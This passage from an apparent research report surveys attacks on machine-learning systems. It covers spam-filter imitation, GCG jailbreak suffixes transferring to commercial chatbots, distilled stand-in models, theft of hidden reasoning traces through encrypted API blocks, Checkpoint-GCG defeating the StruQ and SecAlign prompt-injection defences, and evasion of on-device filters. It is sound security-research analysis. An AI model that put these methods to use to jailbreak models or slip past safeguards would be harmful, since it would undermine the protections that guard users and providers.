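
Proofpoint filters email for other organisations. In 2019, its filter wrote its scores into a message header, one of the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provided code that used such scores to train a copy of the filter. Pearce and Landers presented the work at DerbyCon on 7 September 2019, according to the conference's listing, *42* (2019).

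The header normally goes to the recipient, but a sender could get it by emailing a nonexistent address. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the customer's own mail server might then return a bounce message containing the scores.

PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study of the attack from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the filter, treating each email as an unordered collection of words. They then searched the copy for words that scored especially well or badly, such as "software" and "unsub", which scored badly. They used the results to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

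Accounts differ on how much this achieved. The case study concludes that the emails bypassed the filter. The official vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), mentions only better scores and describes getting malicious emails delivered as a goal. Proofpoint replied that the researchers had copied an interim score, which its product did not use directly to block spam. It also said that the vast majority of customers used a newer engine as well, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The attack therefore showed that wording chosen using a copy of the model can change the real score, but it did not establish whether many more malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

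Scoring each recipient separately should make a copy less useful, because an attacker can't learn from bounced mail how the filter treats a particular real recipient. Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. This is less reassuring, because a copy stays useful as long as most words still raise or lower the score as they did before, and the attacker can collect new scores.

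Proofpoint rated the flaw low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to turn on a setting that rejects mail to unknown recipients before it reaches their own servers, so that no bounce message returns the scores. Customers could also remove the header, which Proofpoint said had no effect on filtering. MITRE ATLAS recommends similar measures against model imitation more generally, including limiting queries and making scores less precise. Less precise scores alone would probably not stop an attacker with thousands of examples, because rounding errors tend to average out in training.

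### Vicuna and the first transferable suffixes

Imitating a chatbot takes a much larger model than imitating a spam filter, and in early 2023 few people could afford to train one from scratch. That February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get the weights.

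At the end of March, university researchers released Vicuna, a model they made by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users had published these conversations on the website ShareGPT, so the researchers didn't have to query ChatGPT themselves. They wanted to build a good open chatbot, but Vicuna was also an imitation of ChatGPT that an attacker could study with full access.

Vicuna might well have existed without the leak, since academic researchers could get LLaMA from Meta. But Meta's licence did not allow others to pass the weights on, so Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Running Vicuna therefore required LLaMA's weights too, and the leak gave people whom Meta had not approved a way to get them. This advantage lasted only until July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for general download.

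Zou and colleagues published their GCG results in the same month. They optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and in some runs also on Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests:

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
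| Made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several suffixes, any of which may work | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The rates in the last row are higher partly because the attacker had several attempts at each request.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Their figures support this only weakly. Suffixes made using Vicuna alone worked nearly as often on PaLM 2, a Google model, as on the two GPT models. Adding Guanaco, which its developers had trained on conversations written by volunteers, raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4. Claude 2 resisted almost all the attacks, but this may be because Anthropic had trained it better against such prompts.

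### Why suffixes often fail on another model

Later studies, including Tan and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models, found that suffixes transfer much less reliably than these results suggested. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* by comparing two closely related models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat.

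They measured how much each part of a prompt affects the model's reading of the user's intent. They added a short phrase that prompts the model to name the intent, removed the prompt's tokens one at a time, and recorded how much the model's scores for the next word changed. In their main example, a request for bomb-making instructions, the two most influential words accounted for 58% of the total effect on both models.

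Lin and colleagues then added a GCG suffix made on the 7B model. On that model, the suffix accounted for 63% of the effect and the two revealing words for 15%. On the 13B model, the suffix's share fell to 35% and the two words' share rose to 26%. The influence of a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences also fell, from 67% to 43%.

Swapping the two halves of the suffix weakened it, reducing its share on the 7B model from 63% to 40%. The researchers conclude that the search overfits, meaning it finds combinations of tokens that depend on the exact weights of the model it runs on.

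Lin and colleagues also say that the 13B model refuses because it focuses on the revealing words again. Their example does not really support this, because the suffix lost influence and every other word gained it, whether revealing or not. The three neutral words in the request rose from 22% to 39%, proportionally as much as the revealing words. These percentages also come from a single request.

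Zou and colleagues did better on some models when they optimised a suffix on several stand-ins at once. Overfitting would explain this, since the suffix can then rely less on the quirks of any one stand-in.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether an attacker could tell in advance which stand-in will work. They used 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with half a billion to 70 billion weights. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial prompts. They then collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in all.

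GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of its ten answers, and its success is the highest score. Luck affects the scores a good deal. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's hidden state at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose hidden states were closest. If two models organise language in the same way, their lists should overlap. The similarity score is

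shared neighbours / all neighbours on either list

Suppose two models' lists of 100 neighbours for each prompt have 60 prompts in common. Together the two lists contain 140 different prompts, so their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two random lists would share about one prompt, for a similarity of 0.005. The measure uses only the lists, so it also works for models whose hidden states have different lengths.

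The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They divided the prompts into successes, which scored at least 0.5 on the target, and failures. They then computed AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

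Very similar models always predicted each other well. Dissimilar models sometimes did too, so low similarity does not protect a target. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight Llama models.

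AUROC also measures only how well the stand-in ranks the prompts. If just ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target and those ten had been the strongest on the stand-in, the AUROC would be 1. A high value means that an attacker can use the stand-in to pick the best candidates from a list, even if few prompts on the list work.

### Training a stand-in on harmless answers

The correlation does not show that making a stand-in more similar would improve transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this directly by training three stand-ins on the answers of models from other families, a process called distillation:

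| Target | Stand-in | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

For the Gemma pair, this means that the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59.

The attacker in this test sends the target 52,000 harmless instructions and sees only its text answers, so the access is black-box by this report's definition. A provider checking for harmful requests would find none during training, though it could notice the volume.

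Training a model on another model's answers can weaken its own safeguards, and a stand-in that complies with everything is useless for developing jailbreaks. To preserve the stand-in's safeguards, the researchers mixed in 5,120 refusals that it had written before training. They then trained it on the whole set in a single pass.

Jailbreaks transferred better after distillation for all three pairs. Angell and colleagues show the gains in charts but do not give figures for individual pairs. They first took the fixed set of prompts, kept those whose strength on the stand-in exceeded a threshold, and measured their average success on the target. Distillation raised this average at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, especially the higher ones.

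They also ran a new attack on each stand-in before and after distillation. The attack first suppresses the part of the model's internal state linked to refusal, which makes the model write a harmful answer. It then uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the unmodified model give the same answer. Prompts from the distilled stand-ins again transferred better at every threshold.

The researchers conclude that greater similarity causes better transfer. But the extra refusals may explain at least part of the gain by making the stand-ins harder to jailbreak, so that only the strongest prompts still passed the threshold. Such prompts would work more often on any target, including one the stand-in had never imitated. Researchers could test this by training a second stand-in on the same refusals, but with its own harmless answers in place of the target's, and comparing the results. An attacker benefits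 either way, but needs the target's answers only if similarity causes the gain.

Similarity between the stand-in and the target rose sharply at the start of training and levelled off well before the end, so collecting more answers of the same kind would probably add little. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because Meta had already trained them on much of the same data. Attack transfer did not track similarity exactly, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

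They recommend that providers rely more on separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, since safety training inside the model does not stop this attack. A separate classifier adds an obstacle that the stand-in has not learned about. But attackers can imitate classifiers too, as they did with Proofpoint's filter, especially if the classifier returns scores.

### Hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models

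Vicuna and the three distilled stand-ins were trained on final answers. Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering, and providers hide this text, partly because it makes better training data: a student model trained on it can copy the method as well as the result. An attacker who obtains the reasoning has gray-box access, since the provider meant to reveal only the answer and perhaps a summary.

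Providers nevertheless send customers the full reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's program returns these with the next message, so the model can continue where it left off without the provider storing anything. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the blocks were often not tied to a particular conversation, customer or model. The researchers could give a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker one to write out the contents. This worked at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and decoding 10,000 blocks would have cost about $720. After the researchers reported the flaw, the attack stopped working at all three companies.

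OpenAI's fix stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to a different model, but did not cover compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, reported that researchers at the security company Xint hid the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in such an item and had older OpenAI models read it back. Xint found the flaw in August 2026 and published it on 26 October, three days after OpenAI deployed a new fix. OpenAI paid a $6,000 reward and did not publish details of the fix.

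Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that the flaw could make imitation cheaper. Xint showed that the reasoning could be extracted but, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, did not report training a model on it.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps imitation. Panfilov and colleagues cite one in which researchers reconstructed the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini from its answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. The experiment did not use the real reasoning, which might help more. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own tests, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding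 and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

Others had already tried to collect such reasoning on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort that began in early July 2026. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of it to the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

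Xint would have had to train a model to test whether stolen reasoning also makes a better stand-in for attacks. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated two other ways to misuse the flaw, neither of which needs a stand-in. They hid malicious instructions inside encrypted reasoning, and they recovered harmful details that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer.

A stand-in trained on the target's reasoning might resemble the target more closely than one trained only on its answers, and the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that a closer resemblance would help jailbreaks transfer. But a stand-in can become better at mathematics without acquiring the target's weaknesses. A direct test would train one stand-in on answers and another on reasoning, then compare how well jailbreaks transfer from each to the target.

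OpenAI has since added further protections. According to O'Shei, classifiers now check whether a model is leaking its reasoning when it calls an outside tool, and the API discards encrypted reasoning if the customer edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it, because the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong often appears there.

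## Checkpoints saved during safety training

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights, on their own computers at intervals during training so that they can resume after a crash or return to an earlier version. These copies are much closer to the finished model than a stand-in trained on its answers. An attacker who obtained only checkpoints would have gray-box access to the finished model. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Under Pressure*, gave their attacker both the checkpoints and the finished weights, which is more than ordinary white-box access, to find out whether defences that had held up in white-box tests would still hold.

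### Two defences against prompt injection

A language model reads the user's instruction and the material it is meant to work on as one stretch of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset.

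Their defence uses a program to put the instruction and the data in separate fields, mark the fields with reserved tokens, and delete those tokens wherever they occur in the data. The researchers then train the model to obey only the instruction field. They leave half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they add a second instruction to the data field of every example that has data, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished, and train the model to answer the original instruction. Handwritten injections then succeeded at most 2% of the time, but GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B.

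Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but never directly lowers the probability of the wrong one, and a language model has so many possible answers that raising one does little to any particular other. SecAlign trains on both. Suppose the instruction asks for a function that tests whether a number is prime, and the data ends with a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer, y₊, is the code, and the bad answer, y₋, is the one about dinosaurs. The loss is

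−log σ(β · [log p(y₊ | x)/p₀(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)/p₀(y₋ | x)])

Here p₀ is the model before this training, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the code by 2 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 10, the bracket is 12 and the loss falls to 0.26. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the bad answers ended at about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

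Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the finished models with three automated attacks, including GCG with full access to the weights. The strongest attack succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took this as a sign that the defence generalises to unknown attacks, but warned that future attacks might evade it.

### Why the starting point matters

GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks and changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck if no single swap helps. In a simplified picture, suffixes are numbered along a line, and the search can check only five places in either direction. On the finished model, suffixes near number 100 work and all those below 90 are equally bad, so a search that starts at 0 finds nothing better to move to.

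On the undefended model, however, suffix 3 works, and the working suffix moves up by about three places with each checkpoint. The search can find 3 first, then 6 on the next checkpoint and 9 on the one after, and continue until it is near 100 without crossing the flat stretch.

Yang and colleagues give a rough mathematical reason to expect this of real models. Let f(s, θ) be the log probability of the attacker's target output when the prompt contains suffix s and the model has weights θ. After one training step,

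f(s, θᵢ₊₁) ≈ f(s, θᵢ) − η ∇f · ∇ℓ

where ℓ is the training loss, η is the learning rate, and both gradients are with respect to the weights. Defensive training works against the attacker's output, so f usually falls, but a small η means that it falls only a little. The old suffix is therefore nearly good enough for the new model. The argument also assumes that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights do, which the researchers do not prove.

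Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, had already used the same idea in reverse. They trained an open model that refuses harmful requests to comply with them, saving checkpoints along the way. They then attacked those checkpoints in order from the most compliant back to the original model. The method improved jailbreak success rates by 20% to 30% over existing attacks on models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

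### From checkpoint to checkpoint

The attack, Checkpoint-GCG, leaves GCG itself unchanged:

1. Choose a set of checkpoints that includes the undefended base model and the finished model.
2. Run GCG on the base model, starting from 20 exclamation marks.
3. Stop when the model gives the target output, after 1,000 steps, or when the loss has hardly changed for 250 steps.
4. Start GCG on the next checkpoint from the best suffix found so far, and continue until the finished model.

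In one example the researchers plot, the suffix often lost some of its effect at a new checkpoint, and a few steps restored it. They also restarted ordinary GCG from exclamation marks at every checkpoint, with the same number of steps. Those runs made progress on the early checkpoints but stayed near zero on later ones, so the inherited suffix explains the attack's success there.

SecAlign training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 898 checkpoints, and attacking all of them wastes effort. The researchers compared several ways to choose, using 20 inputs. The best was to pick checkpoints where the gradient of the training loss is large, because the model is changing most there:

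| Checkpoints chosen | Number | Average GCG steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 898 | 4,228 | 100% |
| Every 10th | 91 | 4,037 | 95% |
| Every 50th | 19 | 4,676 | 65% |
| The first 30 steps, then every 10th | 118 | 3,708 | 100% |
| Gradient size at least 0.05 | 102 | 3,077 | 100% |
| Gradient size at least 0.1 | 64 | 2,033 | 100% |
| Gradient size at least 0.3 | 29 | 1,475 | 90% |
| Gradient size at least 0.5 | 12 | 1,213 | 45% |

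If there are too few checkpoints, the gaps between them are too wide for the suffix found on one to help with the next. The attack took most of its steps between checkpoints 10 and 50, where the gradients were also larger. Suffixes found in this range quickly shifted the finished model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected text, even though the search had not yet been run on the finished model.

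One GCG step takes about three seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, an attack through 64 checkpoints takes about 1.7 hours per input, compared with 25 minutes for the usual 500 steps.

### Success rates with and without checkpoints

For the main test, Yang and colleagues took 50 ordinary tasks and added an instruction to print the word "Hacked" at the end of the data, followed by the suffix. An attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. They ran ordinary GCG on the finished models twice, once with 500 steps and once with as many steps as the checkpoint attack had used on the same input:

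| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 32% | 32% | 84% |

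Extra computation explains little of the gain on SecAlign, since ordinary GCG with the same number of steps improved by at most six points.

The paper overstates the SecAlign result by summarising it as a rise from near zero to 96%. The 96% is for Mistral, where ordinary GCG already succeeded 18% to 22% of the time. The original evaluation did report near-zero rates for GCG, 0% on Llama and 1% on Mistral. But Yang and colleagues found that the original evaluation code optimised suffixes for one prompt format and tested them in another, which probably made the defence look stronger. Their baselines are not entirely consistent either. For 500 steps of GCG against StruQ on Llama, they report 26% in the main results and 42% in a comparison with the earlier figures.

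*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out another weakness of the original tests: they relied mainly on a single injected instruction. The 50-task test uses the same instruction. But Yang and colleagues also tried 20 inputs, each with a different instruction and target phrase. Against SecAlign on Llama, the checkpoint attack succeeded on 80% of these inputs, while ordinary GCG succeeded on 15% with the same number of steps.

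The checkpoints also helped BEAST, an attack that keeps several candidate suffixes at once and uses no gradients. It succeeded on none of 20 inputs when the researchers ran it directly on the same SecAlign model, but on 80% when they carried its suffixes from checkpoint to checkpoint. Other published improvements to GCG helped much less than the checkpoints did. Starting from a suffix that had worked on a different input raised GCG's success rate on that model from 6% to 16%, and swapping several tokens at once also raised it to 16%.

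Checkpoints helped less with jailbreaks. On a Llama model with extra training on 2,000 examples of refusals, a five-token suffix succeeded 56% of the time with ordinary GCG and 68% with checkpoints. Ordinary GCG had only 500 steps in this test, so some of the difference may come from unequal computation.

### Whether an attacker needs the real checkpoints

Developers rarely publish these checkpoints. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would not normally have them, and tested two methods that don't require them.

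One is to make substitutes by interpolation. If an attacker has the weights of both the base model and the defended model, they can compute models in between:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_base + α · θ_defended

For example, a weight that is 0.40 in the base model and 0.50 in the defended one is 0.45 in the model halfway between them. The researchers made 51 such models between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its SecAlign version. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 inputs in an average of 1,205 steps, fewer than any selection of real checkpoints needed to do as well.

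This answers the objection for a defended open model whose base is also public, at least when the defence changes the model as little as SecAlign does. It also suggests that the real checkpoints helped only because they form a gradual path from an easy target to a hard one, since linear interpolation between the two public models worked about as well. Withholding the checkpoints of such a model would give little protection. An attacker without the base model might still create a path by training the defended model to misbehave, as Wang and colleagues did, but they tested this on jailbreaks, not on StruQ or SecAlign.

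Interpolation does not help an attacker who lacks the defended weights. For that case, the researchers used transfer. They first looked for one universal suffix that would work on many inputs, optimising it on ten tasks and testing it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the checkpoint attack's suffix worked on 75.3% of the new tasks, while ordinary GCG's worked on none. (Longer suffixes did worse, falling to 45.5% with 30 tokens, probably because they overfitted to the ten training tasks.)

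They then tried the suffix on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an improved version of the defence:

| Attacker's access to Meta-SecAlign-8B | Suffix from ordinary GCG | Suffix from Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send prompts | 0% | 63.9% |
| Has the final weights and optimises the suffix further | 0% after 5,000 steps | 78.3% after 5 steps |

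An attacker doesn't need leaked checkpoints, because SecAlign's code and training data are public. They can apply SecAlign to a public model, save every checkpoint, and use the result as a stand-in for the target. But the stand-in has to be closely related to the target. Universal suffixes made on the Mistral and Qwen models transferred 0% of the time. The experiments therefore don't refute the objection for a commercial model with secret weights and an unknown base, and the researchers tested no such model. Also, a suffix that makes a model print one harmless word may not make it send an email or reveal a password.

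### What the white-box tests missed

White-box testing, which is meant to represent the worst case, made Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign look safer than it was. With access to every weight of the finished model, GCG found a working suffix for 12% of the inputs, although one existed for at least 88%. An attacker with the weights can measure exactly how well any suffix works but cannot try them all, because a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. A low success rate therefore shows that one search failed, but working suffixes may still exist.

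*May I have your Attention?* broke both defences with a better attack that needed only the finished weights and changed what the search aims for. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, when choosing the next word. The attack first looks for tokens that draw attention to the injected instruction, concentrating on the parts of the model where attention most affects the target output. After 350 steps, it switches to ordinary GCG for another 150, so it also works by giving GCG a better starting point.

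With a 20-token suffix, the attack succeeded on 75% of 40 inputs to the SecAlign version of Mistral, compared with 32.5% for GCG alone. On Llama, the rates were 20% and 12.5%, but adding five tokens raised them to 57.5% and 32.5%. With 35 tokens, GCG alone reached 45% on Llama and 70% on Mistral, so the original evaluation's good results were also partly due to the short suffix.

The failure was therefore specific to that attack, and a tester with only the final weights could have found the weakness by inventing a stronger attack. On Llama with a 20-token suffix, checkpoints still appear to give a large advantage, at 88% against 20%, though the two studies used different samples of inputs.

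### Checkpoints as an auditing tool

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers run the checkpoint attack on their own models before release. Developers already produce the checkpoints during training, and they don't have to guess what new attack someone will invent. Saving the checkpoints takes a manageable amount of storage. A full copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 100 copies take 1.6 terabytes. SecAlign trains small added matrices that amount to less than 0.5% of the weights, and saving only those for all 100 checkpoints would take under 10 gigabytes.

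An audit of this kind can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it is safe, because the checkpoint attack is also a search and can fail. The audit also requires an early version of the model that is easy to attack, which defensive training provides because it starts from an undefended model.

Developers could also use the suffixes they find for further training. In a small experiment, the researchers added suffixes from the checkpoint attack to 30 training examples and continued SecAlign training on Llama. When they ran the checkpoint attack again on 20 other inputs, its success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%, and training on the injected instruction without a suffix lowered it to 95%. All the training examples and tests used the same instruction to print "Hacked", so the model may have learned to resist little besides that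 instruction. For now, the researchers recommend adding separate detectors and strict limits on what an AI agent can do with its tools, so that a successful injection causes less harm.

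## Models delivered to the user's own device

A developer can keep its checkpoints private, but a model that runs on customers' phones and PCs has to be stored on them. Many apps and operating systems now run models locally, for example to filter text messages, detect malware or recognise what is in a photograph. This keeps personal data on the device, works offline and avoids the delay of contacting a server. It also gives a copy of the model to anyone who installs the product, including attackers.

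An attacker with a copy of the model can inspect the installed files and query the model as often as they like without paying. The company doesn't see these queries and can't stop them. Companies usually install the same model on every device, so an input that works on the attacker's copy should also work on a victim's, whereas an input developed on a stand-in model might not.

An attacker who can run a model but cannot read its weights sees only the model's output, which may be a score, a label or some text. Reading the weights gives the attacker white-box access.

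One advantage of having the weights is speed. A phone that needs 10 milliseconds per image would take 25 minutes to run the about 150,000 score queries needed to estimate one gradient for a 224-by-224 image. An attack of 100 steps would take almost two days, compared with a few seconds for an attacker with the weights.

### Getting from an app to its gradients

SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the service's image model from a Pixel 6 phone and attacked it.

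The model was easy to find because most apps run their models with one of a few standard programs, and each uses a file format with recognisable markers. SafetyCore's model was in Google's TensorFlow Lite format, which has a fixed four-character code near the start of the file.

Encryption can hide a model stored on a phone, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it. An attacker who controls the phone can copy the model then, unless secure hardware protects it, as in *TZ-LLM* (2025).

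The extracted file could not produce gradients, because mobile formats only support running a model forwards. Guyomard and colleagues used a conversion tool, REOM, to rebuild it in PyTorch, the software most researchers use for attacks. The tool also had to undo quantization, which stores each weight as a small whole number to save memory. If q is the stored number, s a scale and z an offset, the original weight is approximately

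w ≈ s · (q − z)

For example, with a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 10, a weight of 0.507 becomes 35.35, which the developer rounds to 35. The attacker computes 0.02 × (35 − 10) = 0.50. The error is at most 0.01 for any weight within the range the stored numbers cover. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference in behaviour between the model on the phone and their reconstruction.

The researchers worked out what the model's four outputs meant by feeding it explicit and harmless pictures. Some outputs rose above 0.5 only for the explicit ones. They then ran projected gradient descent, which repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. When they sent three harmless pictures altered this way to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and displayed a warning.

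Guyomard and colleagues say that the same method lets explicit pictures through, but for ethical reasons they do not show this. They also say that an attacker could fully bypass the filter with any picture, but their three examples are not enough to establish this. They resized the pictures to fit the model exactly and avoided JPEG because its compression would have removed some of the changes. They give no success rate and report no fix from Google.

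### Cylance's antivirus

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes how its researchers found a way to get malware past the product using only an installed copy.

With detailed logging turned on, the product recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, scored −852. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the researchers got scores without decrypting it. They wrote a small program that passed the encrypted model to Cylance's own scoring component, which returned −0.852764 for the same file. Skylight Cyber could therefore query the real scorer directly, without training a copy as the attackers of Proofpoint's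 spam filter had to.

The researchers learned from the code that the product turned each program into 7,000 numbers before scoring it. Many of these numbers depended on the text strings in the file, such as messages and names. Strings were a convenient target because an attacker can add them to the end of a program without affecting how it runs. But the model stored the strings only as hashes, short codes that do not reveal the original text, so the researchers could not read directly from the model which strings counted as harmless.

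The researchers found that a second component could override the network's verdict for programs that closely resembled one of a few dozen known families, including the online game Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance had added this exception after the network misclassified the game, and had later retrained the network to score such programs higher. They bought the game, copied about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and added them to Mimikatz, which raised its score from −852 to 999.

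Skylight Cyber considered making the malware match the exception itself, but dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. SC Media reported that the exceptions caused the network's bias towards the game, but Skylight Cyber had offered this only as a guess.

The researchers then decrypted the model's data and kept only the strings whose hashes appeared in it, which reduced the addition to 60 kilobytes. They tested the method on two sets of malware:

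| Test set | Accepted as harmless |
|---|---|
| The ten most common malware families of May 2019, from a published list | 100% |
| 384 malicious files from online collections | 88.54% |

For the larger set, the researchers added the strings several times to each file. The attack needed no gradients. They learned which strings mattered by reading the weights, but they had already found a working attack by running the scorer.

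Cylance disputed that the attack was a universal bypass. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests but does not describe the files tested. Even that rate would be enough for an attacker, who can check each file on a private copy of the product and send only those it does not detect.

*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight Cyber did not warn Cylance before publishing. Cylance released an automatic patch on 21 July, three days after publication. The patch added checks for manipulated files, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

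Cylance called the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that its original attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance told the firm that it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could not verify this.

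### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. A model called NeuralHash would run on the user's device and turn each photo into a 96-bit hash. The device would compare the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known images, but would be unable to determine whether there was a match.

NeuralHash was meant to give similar pictures the same hash, so that resizing or cropping a photo would not hide it, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A neural network first turns the picture into 128 numbers that describe its content. A fixed matrix then turns these into 96 numbers, y₁ to y₉₆. Each bit of the hash is 1 if the corresponding number is positive and 0 if not.

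Apple's software already contained the NeuralHash model. On 18 August, before the system launched, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a version rebuilt from code in iOS 14.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech* reports that within hours someone else claimed to have found a collision, two clearly different pictures with the same hash.

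Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, studied such attacks systematically. They extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac, which gave them white-box access. To force a collision, they changed a photo step by step to lower the loss

(1/96) · Σ max(0, −tᵢ · yᵢ)

where tᵢ is 1 if bit i of the desired hash is 1, and −1 if it is 0. For example, if yᵢ is 0.3 and the desired bit is 0, the term for that bit is 0.3. It falls to zero once yᵢ is no longer positive. A further term in the loss kept the altered photo looking like the original.

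They also tried to evade detection by changing a photo's hash, both with gradients and with ordinary photo editing:

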